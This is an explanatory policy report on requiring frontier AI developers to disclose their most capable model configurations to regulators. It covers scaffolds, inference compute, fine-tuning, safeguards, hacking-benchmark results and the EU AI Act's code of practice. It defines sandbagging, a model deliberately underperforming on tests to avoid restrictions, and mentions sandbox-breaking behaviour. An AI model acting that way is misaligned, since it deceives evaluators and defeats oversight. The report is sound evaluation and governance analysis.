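# Requiring AI developers to disclose the most capable configurations of their frontier models to regulators

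## What is a model's configuration, and what would disclosing the strongest one mean?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It has learned from very large amounts of text and other data to write, reason, code and operate software. A handful of companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They test each new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and some governments now require them to report on the risks. Each test examines the model in a particular set-up, but the same model can do much more or much less depending on the software around it, how long it has to work and how it is restricted.

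One possible response is to require developers to tell a regulator about the most capable configurations they know of, including those they do not sell. No existing law appears to require exactly this, though several come close. The question is whether the regulator should know about the strongest configuration or only the one on sale.

### The parts of a configuration

A configuration is a particular version of a model together with its prompts, tools, surrounding software, computing budget and safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between a model, such as GPT-5, and a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

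The core of a configuration is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that largely determine how the model turns an input into an output. Developers set them in a long and expensive first run over huge datasets, then refine them in further rounds of training. Along the way they save copies called checkpoints, and several checkpoints can have the same name. Anthropic gave two checkpoints of its Mythos Preview model to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks from end to end. A developer can also fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on narrower material. This produces a new set of weights, and so a new version.

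The system prompt is text that gives a model instructions and background before the user's first message. It might tell the model to act as a terse customer-service assistant, or as a programmer who checks every result twice. Rewriting it takes minutes and doesn't change the model's weights.

A language model on its own only produces text. Tools let that text have effects. A program reads certain outputs as commands, runs a web search or a piece of code, and feeds the result back to the model. The software that manages this loop is called the scaffold. It can also let a model plan, keep notes, retry after a failure or divide work among copies of itself. Not every part of a scaffold helps. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes an experiment in which tools, long-term memory and the connecting software each improved performance, while the system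 prompt on its own made it slightly worse.

Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model. Researchers usually count it in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues allowed between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, roughly ten to a thousand times the number usually allowed on the tests they used. A model can use these tokens serially, in one long line of work, or in parallel, across many shorter ones. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long line of work the scaffold has to replace older material with a summary.

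Giving a model more attempts at a task raises the chance that it succeeds at least once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, then at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that solves a task one time in twenty would, given fifty tries, solve it at least once about 92% of the time. Real attempts often fail in similar ways, which makes the gain smaller. A person or a program also has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy when the task is to break into a test server but hard when it is to design a new molecule.

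The last part of a configuration is its safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to prevent harmful use. Refusal training changes the weights, filters are separate programs that read requests and replies, and monitoring looks for signs of misuse. A filter can also change which model answers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 block a request, as they do for high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research, a different Anthropic model replies instead. Anyone who measured Fable's hacking skill through the public product would partly be measuring that other model.

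### One model in four set-ups

Suppose a developer has built a model called Heron. It exists in the following forms.

| Set-up | Version | Tools and scaffold | Budget per task | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Released version | Web search | Seconds or minutes | Refusal training, filters, monitoring |
| Paid agent | Released version | Terminal, code editor, memory | Hours | The same |
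| Internal research agent | Newer checkpoint | The company's own code and computers; many copies at once | Days | Refusal training, monitoring, few filters |
| Helpful-only test version | Released version, retrained not to refuse | A plain scaffold built by the test team | Whatever the test plan allows | Almost none |

Each configuration responds differently when asked to find an unknown flaw in widely used server software and write code that exploits it. The chatbot refuses. The paid agent, if asked to review the software for bugs, may well find the flaw in an afternoon, but a filter stops it from writing the exploit. The research agent has the skill and computing power to go much further, but its users are busy training the next model and may never have tried it on such a task. The helpful-only version, which follows instructions without refusing harmful ones, starts immediately but runs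 out of budget.

There are therefore at least four answers to the question of what Heron can do, and an outsider who knew only the chatbot would be badly wrong about the others. Quite possibly, none of the four is the most dangerous configuration. That might be the newer checkpoint, retrained not to refuse and run in the research scaffold for a week, a combination the developer may never have tried. Developers can disclose only what they know, so a workable requirement would cover the strongest *known* configuration, meaning the one with the best result that the developer has itself recorded on a named task within a named budget. This may be a different configuration for each task.

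Heron is invented, but its forms have real counterparts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in those fields must apply for access to Mythos. The arrangement began in June with the pair's predecessors, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when Anthropic offered the less restricted one only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Other configurations are used only for testing. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic ran another of its models, Opus 5.5, with the safeguards switched off for one comparison of bug-finding skill.

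The research agent is an example of internal deployment, a developer's use of a model in its own work. Much of the literature counts only systems that are available only inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) also counts models that customers can use, as long as they do privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure. This broader definition is more useful for disclosure, because a model sold to the public can run internally with better tools and a far larger budget. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) explains that it is still an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment at all.

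A developer's internal models can be much more capable than the ones it sells. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal research and reported in November 2026 on three unreleased models. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, the last of which finished training in September or October. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, is a variant of Model 3. He also quotes a description of the early version that METR tested as stronger at AI research than the released one. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, then, it already had a variant of the same model that was stronger, at least at AI research, and a newer model.

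In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that capabilities and risks come increasingly from the scaffold and the computing power used to run a system, so the amount of computation used to train a model is an increasingly incomplete basis for deciding whether to regulate it. They propose regulating the company instead of the model. A duty to disclose configurations would instead address the same problem by changing what the company has to describe.

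### Bringing out what a model can do

Developers have to test a model to find out how capable it is. This work is called elicitation, and it involves trying better prompts, tools, scaffolds, budgets or further training until the full range of the model's abilities shows. If testers stop too early, they underestimate the model, a problem called under-elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) traces this concern to the research organisation Apollo Research, which observed that models often fail a task without tools or a scaffold but succeed with them.

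Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. The word most often refers to a model that does worse than it could, perhaps because it has detected signs that it is being tested and that a high score would lead to restrictions. It can also refer to a developer that deliberately arranges a weak test. An outsider can't tell from a low score alone whether the cause was a weak model, a hurried tester or a deliberate choice, which is one reason a regulator would learn so little from it.

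Some developers already try to test their models in very capable configurations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's commitment to test with its highest system settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best scaffolds available. The company treats its results as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds keep improving after the test. A truthful filing to a regulator about the strongest known configuration can therefore be out of date within months, even if the model's weights haven't changed.

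### What a developer could hand over

"Disclosing a configuration" could mean handing over any of three things: a description of it, its test results, or working access to it.

A description would list which checkpoint Heron's research agent runs on, which tools it has, how many copies work together and what the filters let through. It takes little work to produce and is fairly easy to keep secure, but it does not show how good the agent is. Test results do, provided they come with enough description to interpret them, because a 40% success rate after one short attempt is a very different finding from a 40% success rate after a week of parallel work. Working access means that the regulator, or a tester acting for it, can run the configuration, which is possible through a secure connection to the developer's own computers without a copy of the weights. Only access lets an outsider check a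 result directly, but it requires the most staff time and computing power and carries the greatest security risk. It also depends on the description, because testers who get the model without its scaffold will probably fail to draw out its full capabilities.

Existing proposals and rules already treat these as separate items. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) lists system documentation and evaluation results separately among the things companies should share about internal systems. Europe's main text on this is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers who sign it must keep detailed descriptions and test results ready for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The chapter separately entitles the teams that evaluate a model to access the version with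 the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. These teams may be the company's own or independent, but they do not include the regulator.

### Disclosure, publication and permission

A developer can disclose information to a regulator without making it public. Under the European chapter, signatories send the AI Office a safety document on each model, called a Model Report. They publish at most a summary, which may leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards. For internal models, Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest giving the public high-level summaries and giving regulators or trusted third parties the sensitive details. They add that in some cases a developer could later publish what it has already told the regulator.

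METR's study of Anthropic shows how a developer can disclose more to an outside reviewer than to the public, although METR is a private body and Anthropic invited it in. The company gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and other internal data, and let METR interview its researchers. It then redacted much of the public version. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the missing details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

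Disclosure is also different from licensing. A licence requirement stops a developer from releasing or using a model until an authority approves, while a pure disclosure duty only requires it to file information. The European chapter leans towards disclosure, since the signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, decides whether its model meets them and reports the decision to the AI Office. The difference matters politically because people who would accept a reporting rule may well oppose a licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention licensing as a standard complaint against rules aimed at models. In practice, a disclosure duty can come close to a licence, for example if a developer had to file a month before release and the regulator could object within that month.

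## How much can the configuration change what a model can do?

A new set-up around an unchanged model has nearly doubled its score in some tests and made no measurable difference in others. The effect depends largely on the task and on how good the first set-up was.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to put such gains on a common scale. They converted each gain into extra training compute, because five extra points on a maths test are not the same amount of progress as five on a reading test. The compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*, where *C* is the computing power used to train the model and *C*′ is the amount that would produce the improved score without the enhancement. For example, if a model scores 50% on a test and 60% with a calculator, and a similar model would need five times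 the training compute to reach 60% without one, the calculator has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

The team took its numbers from published papers and ran no experiments of its own. Most of the techniques it reviewed had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Toolformer, for example, was a small model trained to call a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had used about twenty times as much training compute. Toolformer's extra training used only about 0.1% as much compute as its original training. Other techniques take little compute to develop but a lot to run. In one, a second model rates a hundred candidate answers to a maths problem and submits the best one. This had a gain of more than 26, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute.

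Gains vary by task, so a model with a gain of 20 on arithmetic won't necessarily match one with twenty times the training on other tasks. The most uneven case in the review is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model refined with human feedback, which had a gain above 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues had more confidence in the general pattern than in any single estimate. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so the 2023 figures don't measure how much is left to gain today. The best evidence on that comes from studies in 2025 and 2026 that kept a model fixed and changed one part of its set-up.

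### Scaffolds and tools

One of the largest recent jumps came on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of published scientific papers. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard runs the test, and its page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists this Anthropic model at 42% in the organisers' own scaffold and 33% in a general-purpose one. The model reached 78% in Anthropic's programming scaffold, according to the leaderboard's *Claude Code* page. That run was also cheaper, at $87 against $169, so extra spending doesn't explain the gain.

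According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the organisers learned of this configuration from the researcher Nicholas Carlini, who contacted them within days of their publishing the lower score. They spent three days checking his result. The margin grew when they corrected some grading errors by hand, and the benchmark's page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, now lists it as solved. Anyone who relied on the published score that week would have badly underestimated a model that was already on sale.

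METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no gain from using either scaffold. METR measures models by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete with a set probability. The paper compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a bare loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's programming scaffold, with GPT-5 in Triframe, where copies of the model propose and rate each action before the scaffold carries one out. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex came out ahead of Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

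METR's explanation is that programmers normally check in on these products as they work, whereas its tests run unattended. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. METR also thought its adaptation of the two products was a little rough.

Claude Code nearly doubled a model's score compared with the CORE-Bench scaffold but added nothing over METR's simple loop. The tasks differed, but so did the baseline scaffolds. METR's loop probably already drew out most of what Opus 4.5 could do, and the CORE-Bench scaffold clearly didn't. A scaffold's gain is always measured against another scaffold, so a very large gain may mostly show that the other scaffold was poor.

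*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) provides a more controlled comparison of five models in three scaffolds, running each combination three times on the same 139 questions. GAIA questions require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold was ReAct, another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a full plan before acting. On the harder questions, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 but by only 6 for GPT-5.5. The Opus figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points.

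Starace's ReAct scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, so the tool may explain some of the gap. This matters less here than it would in a study of scaffolds, because the configuration a developer would disclose includes both tools and scaffold. A more serious limitation is that every model ran with its reasoning mode off, and the gaps might be different with it on.

For coding, the differences in success are smaller. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that changing the scaffold around the same model moved its pass rate by at most 8 percentage points, but changed the number of tokens it used per solved task by a factor of up to 40. On a tight budget, that difference could determine which tasks the model finishes.

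MAI-DxO is Microsoft's scaffold for medical diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with a few sentences about a patient and has to ask for everything else, including test results. MAI-DxO makes one language model play five doctors, who between them track the most likely diagnoses, choose tests, argue against the leading theory, watch the cost and check for mistakes. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model on its own settled on antibiotic poisoning and ordered a brain scan. When run through MAI-DxO, the same model asked about hand sanitiser first and got the diagnosis right at less than a quarter of the cost.

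Over all the cases, o3 scored 78.6% with a minimal prompt and 81.9% with MAI-DxO, which was not a statistically significant difference. It reached 85.5% when several panels worked in parallel and another panel chose the final answer. Across models from several companies, the average gain was 11 points, and weaker models gained most. A later study in *Science* also found larger gains for weaker models. According to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, which relays a TechCrunch report, MAI-DxO added about four points to GPT-5's 78.9% but raised Google's smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4% to nearly 69%. MAI-DxO did not significantly improve results on emergency-department cases.

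Adding agents can slightly reduce accuracy. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* reports that a diagnostic agent was right 88.4% of the time alone and 87.1% of the time when a second agent criticised its conclusions.

### More computing power per task

The strongest evidence on inference compute comes from hacking tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security firm Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than testers usually allow, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model's success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, which is a little over five points per doubling. Models solved about 8%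 of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

At the 50-million-token limit, an average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, which a criminal could easily afford. A full evaluation costs far more because it involves many tasks and several runs of each.

The token budget also changes the length of task a model appears able to complete. For its regular estimates, AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per task, which it acknowledged understated what frontier models could do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* later compared that limit with 50 million tokens. With the larger budget, the length of cyber task that frontier models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours of expert work to about 14. The estimated upward trend across the past year's models was also about 60% steeper.

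This seems to be because longer tasks need more tokens, whatever the model's skill. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on work that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, a simulated network attack AISI uses, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

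Outside hacking, the gains are much more uneven. McFadyen and colleagues ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in the same scaffold. The table shows the average gains in percentage points. The last column compares ten short attempts with one long attempt at the same total cost, and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from splitting it into ten attempts |
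|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 18.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench Hard (clinical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 28.3 |

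The gains in the middle rows are small partly because testers already allow millions of tokens on the two software benchmarks, so the comparison starts from a high budget. AISI reports that performance on the same benchmarks improves by about 25% when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On Terminal-Bench, all six models were still improving at the highest budget tested.

On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. A model that answers a clinical question wrongly gets no error message. McFadyen and colleagues add that a flat curve may also be due to the scaffold, so it shows only that the model gained nothing more in that set-up.

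Other results suggest that performance on some coding tasks has a ceiling. When METR raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the estimated time horizon barely changed. Many models also have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason. Snorkel AI reports that, under the strictest scoring, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 16.3% of a coding benchmark's 196 checkpoints at extra-high effort and 14.8% at medium effort. The difference is three checkpoints, which could easily be chance, and the extra-high run cost almost three times as much. The two runs also used slightly different versions of Codex.

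### Repeated and parallel attempts

A model can be given more attempts by letting it revise a submitted answer or start afresh within the same run. In experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, resubmission raised scores on all five benchmarks by between 6 and 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9 when it was not.

The last column of the table shows that parallel attempts helped most on the two benchmarks made up of questions rather than practical tasks. The HealthBench figure is not directly comparable with the one beside it, because the researchers converted HealthBench's graded scores into passes and failures for this analysis. The figure also applies only if someone can pick out the best answer, which may take another doctor when the answer is a medical opinion.

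Newer models gained less from parallel attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the most recent, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, although the sample had only twelve problems. This is probably because these models can make use of a long run that an older model would have wasted, and splitting the budget stops each attempt too early. The most capable configuration for a given budget can therefore change from one version of a model to the next.

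### Further training

A fine-tuned model is strictly a new version, but it belongs in the comparison because fine-tuning is much cheaper than the first training run. The techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed typically cost less than 1% as much.

*Cyber-Zero* (2025) directly measured how much extra training improved a model's performance on hacking tasks. It trained Qwen3-14B, a small model with downloadable weights, on synthetic records of agents working through security challenges. On the NYU CTF Bench, a set of hacking exercises, the training raised the share of tasks solved in a single attempt almost fourfold, from 2.0% to 7.7%. With two attempts, the retrained model solved 9.6%, so it still failed more than nine tasks in ten. The original model scored lower at every number of attempts up to five, so a few more tries did not make up for the missing training.

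Public evidence on frontier models is thinner, because few outsiders can retrain them freely, but developers report gains from training a model inside the scaffold it will run in. Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) describes a coding model that the company trained in its GitHub Copilot scaffold and then specialised for Excel. Microsoft says the version now running in Excel performs about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks, at a lower cost.

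Training of this kind fits the weights to a particular scaffold, so a tester who uses a different one may get a lower score. METR raised this possibility about its own null result, which came from testing plain GPT-5 in Codex. It thought that GPT-5-Codex, the version made for that scaffold, might do much better there, but doubted that the time horizon would more than double.

### Do the gains carry over to dangerous tasks?

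Larger token budgets do improve hacking performance, at least in simulations. In its first evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, AISI found that the model was still improving on simulated network attacks at 100 million tokens, the most AISI allowed. The newer checkpoint that McFadyen and colleagues studied did level off on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack, but only after completing most of the steps. The simulated networks lack some security features of real ones, which makes them easier targets. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them.

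Attackers may also gain more from a large budget than defenders do. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares an offensive benchmark, Cybench, with a defensive one, BOTS v1, in which models do the work of a company's security team. On Cybench, success rose with the money and tokens spent on each task, because the models could explore for longer and recover from mistakes. On BOTS v1, extra spending led to no meaningful improvement, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than some of its rivals. Two benchmarks can't establish that this difference holds for offence and defence in general, but a developer that tested only defensive work could easily conclude that the budget hardly matters.

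None of these studies measured how much a model could help with biological or chemical weapons. If AISI is right that extra computing power helps most where a model can check its own work, the gains in weapons work should be smaller, since checking a laboratory procedure usually means carrying it out. The gains could still be large where software can do the checking, such as in designing a molecule to score well in a simulation. The medical results are the closest comparison, and they are mixed. HealthBench scores hardly moved with a larger budget, while MAI-DxO helped weaker models a great deal on cases where they could ask for more information.

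### Do newer models depend less on their scaffold?

Better models may need less help from the software around them, and some evidence supports this. MAI-DxO helped the strongest models much less than the weaker ones. A new version can also make up for a lower effort setting. According to Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*, Fable 5 at lower effort often matched or beat earlier models at their highest effort.

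Starace registered this prediction before running the GAIA experiment, but the results went against it. On the harder questions, the most capable of the three Anthropic models gained the most from a structured scaffold. Starace also cites an older comparison in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of software problems with little elicitation and 62% with a lot. The gap was 29 points in that old model and 28 in a much newer one, so the results give little sign that the problem is going away, although the tasks were different.

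Newer models' performance clearly depends more on inference compute than older models' did. AISI and Irregular found that models released before November 2025 gained less from very large inference budgets, while newer ones kept improving. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models also levelled off sooner than their successors. A test with a small fixed budget is therefore likely to miss more of a new model's ability than it missed of an old one's.

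AISI notes that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. For some tasks, a developer's strongest known configuration may therefore run on an older model.

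## What do European and Asian rules already require?

The European Union's rules come closest to requiring developers to disclose their strongest known configuration. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice have to test their models in strong configurations and tell a regulator how they did it. But they don't have to identify the strongest configuration they know of, and most of the information is due only when a model goes on sale. South Korea, China and the United Kingdom require less.

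### The AI Act and its voluntary code

The AI Act is binding law and places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses such a risk. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Act is vague about how developers should meet their duties and that the voluntary code of practice supplies the detail. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this in another way.

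Five articles of the Act matter most for configurations.

| Article | What it provides | What it means for configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | Developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure | Developers must test, but the article doesn't list the configurations |
| 91 | The Commission can request documents and any other information it needs to check compliance | The Commission could ask about a particular configuration |
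| 92 | The Commission, or experts it appoints, can evaluate a model | The Commission could test a particular configuration itself |
| 93 | The Commission can require a developer to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The Commission could act on what a strong configuration can do |
| 101 | The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Fines also cover incomplete or misleading answers |

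Under Article 91, the developer must supply what the European Commission requests, and each request must warn of the fines for a false or incomplete reply. The Commission's power to evaluate models goes further. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the kinds of access it can demand, including the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the developer's own staff have. The Commission can also set minimum speeds, which matters if it wants to run many copies at once, and can make the developer switch off logging that would show what the testers are doing.

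In principle, the Commission could run the research agent built on Heron, the invented model with four set-ups, much as the company's own engineers do. But it would first have to know that the agent existed, and neither article requires the developer to disclose that without being asked.

The code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, but not with the code's detailed testing rules.

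### Which versions count as the model

The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines "model" broadly, so that one model can have many versions, which may differ in their fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. A "version" in this sense is close to a configuration. When signatories assess a systemic risk, they must consider all the versions that together create it, including the most advanced versions, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and any widely used versions. The chapter also states that assessments should consider the surrounding software and the computing power available when the model runs, as far as the developer can reasonably foresee them.

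Heron's developer would therefore have to assess the helpful-only version as well as the public chatbot, and probably the research agent too, although it runs on a newer checkpoint. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one large training run as the same model, so a later checkpoint from Heron's run would be another version of Heron. A new run would produce a new model with its own paperwork.

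### How hard a developer has to test

Appendix 3.2 of the chapter requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation techniques to reduce the risk of under-elicitation and of sandbagging by the model. Examples include fine-tuning the model, improving prompts, and changing the inference compute, scaffold and tools. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation skills of people who might misuse the model. They must also test the model as others are likely to use it, including with the scaffolds and tools in products that the developer is planning or knows to exist for similar models.

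Suppose Heron's developer is assessing the risk that a criminal gang will use the model to break into company networks. The test team would have to give Heron at least the tools and scaffold that such a gang could put together. The appendix doesn't specify the gang's budget, but the chapter's rules on protecting model weights describe a comparable adversary with about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. AISI's hacking runs averaged around $10 each, so a tenth of that money would pay for roughly ten thousand of them. A test with five short attempts per task would therefore poorly represent what the gang could do with Heron.

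Neither minimum clearly covers the research agent, because no gang could build it and the developer doesn't plan to sell it. The developer would have to test Heron in the agent's scaffold only if "state of the art" requires it. The chapter defines that phrase as the forefront of research and technology, beyond what companies already accept as best practice. This wording allows a regulator to argue that a company's best private scaffold qualifies, but it also allows the company to reply that the phrase refers to what the field knows, not its own unpublished tools.

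The chapter addresses several ways a test can go wrong. Test teams must have enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and enough engineering help to fix bugs or refusals that lower a score. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. When signatories judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must also leave a safety margin for tests that fail to draw out a model's full capabilities and for improvements after the assessment.

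### What the AI Office receives

The Model Report must describe the versions on the market or in use and how their safeguards and risks differ. The chapter defines "use" to include the developer's own use. Once Heron is on sale, its report should therefore also cover the research agent, at least in outline.

Measure 7.3 requires much more detail about tests. The developer must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, explain how it elicited the model in each evaluation, and compare scores across versions and test settings. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. An official could notice from these samples, for example, that Heron kept running out of tokens just before it finished.

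The same measure requires a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk with the model "fully elicited". This is the closest the chapter comes to requiring disclosure of the strongest known configuration. However, the comparison uses an estimate of the full range of abilities that testers could bring out, and the developer doesn't have to state which configuration produced its best recorded result.

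A more practical weakness is that Measure 7.3 covers the results of "model evaluations", which the chapter defines as a technique for assessing systemic risk, but developers also learn about their models in other ways. If Heron's engineers found that a new scaffold doubled its success at debugging the company's code, they would know of a stronger configuration without having run a risk evaluation. The company could reasonably doubt whether that result belonged in the report, even though a model that is better at debugging may also be better at finding flaws to exploit.

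Signatories must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time they first offer the model in the EU. They can send parts of it up to 15 business days late if they supply an interim report straight away and the office considers that they are acting in good faith. The report must be unredacted unless national security laws require redactions. That exception could matter for American developers that test their models with classified material.

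A developer must then update the report if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The examples in Measure 7.6 include further training, access to additional tools and an increase in inference compute. The code is unusually well suited to the problem because the duty can arise even when the weights haven't changed. If the developer makes the change itself and puts it on the market, it must finish the update before release. Otherwise it has a "reasonable" time to update the report, and must deliver the new version within five business days of approving it internally.

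However, a stronger configuration doesn't trigger an update by itself. If the developer finds a scaffold that raises Heron's hacking score from 30% to 50% but still considers the risk acceptable, it can argue that its case holds and delay the update. For its most capable models on the market, though, it must usually send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip that update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools and computing power haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed.

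### What independent evaluators receive

Measure 3.5 covers testing after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market for each systemic risk, and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. They must also share the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, where available. To comply, a developer has to work out which of its marketed versions is best at hacking, for example. A duty to disclose the strongest known configuration would require much the same judgement.

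However, the measure covers only models on the market. Heron's evaluators could expect access to the version of the model used in the paid agent and a counterpart without refusal training, but not to the newer checkpoint that the company uses for research. They may publish their findings if they follow certain rules, and the developer can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days. The AI Office could therefore learn about a stronger configuration from outsiders before the developer's next report, as the organisers of CORE-Bench did when a researcher sent them a much better result.

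### Models that never go on sale

The largest gap is in timing. Before a model reaches the market, signatories only have to run lighter tests that aren't required to meet the elicitation standard in Appendix 3.2. They choose when to run these tests, for example whenever training or inference compute reaches a certain level. The full assessment and the Model Report come later, and may never come if the developer keeps the model for its own use.

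The AI Office does get some warning, because developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models. Each Model Report must also outline how the developer intends to improve the model over the next six months and how its more advanced models may differ. But an official who reads that a future model will probably be better at cyberattacks still doesn't know how good the current prototype is at them.

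Anthropic, for example, already had a newer model when it released Mythos 5.2. Under the code, the report on Mythos 5.2 should have outlined how such a successor might differ, but the successor's own test results would be due only when Anthropic released it in the EU. The Commission might be able to ask for them sooner under Article 91, but only if the Act turns out to cover internal deployment.

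### What developers have published about elicitation

Outsiders can't read the Model Reports, but they can read what developers publish. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the published accounts of eight developers with the standard in Appendix 3.2. It found relevant information from three.

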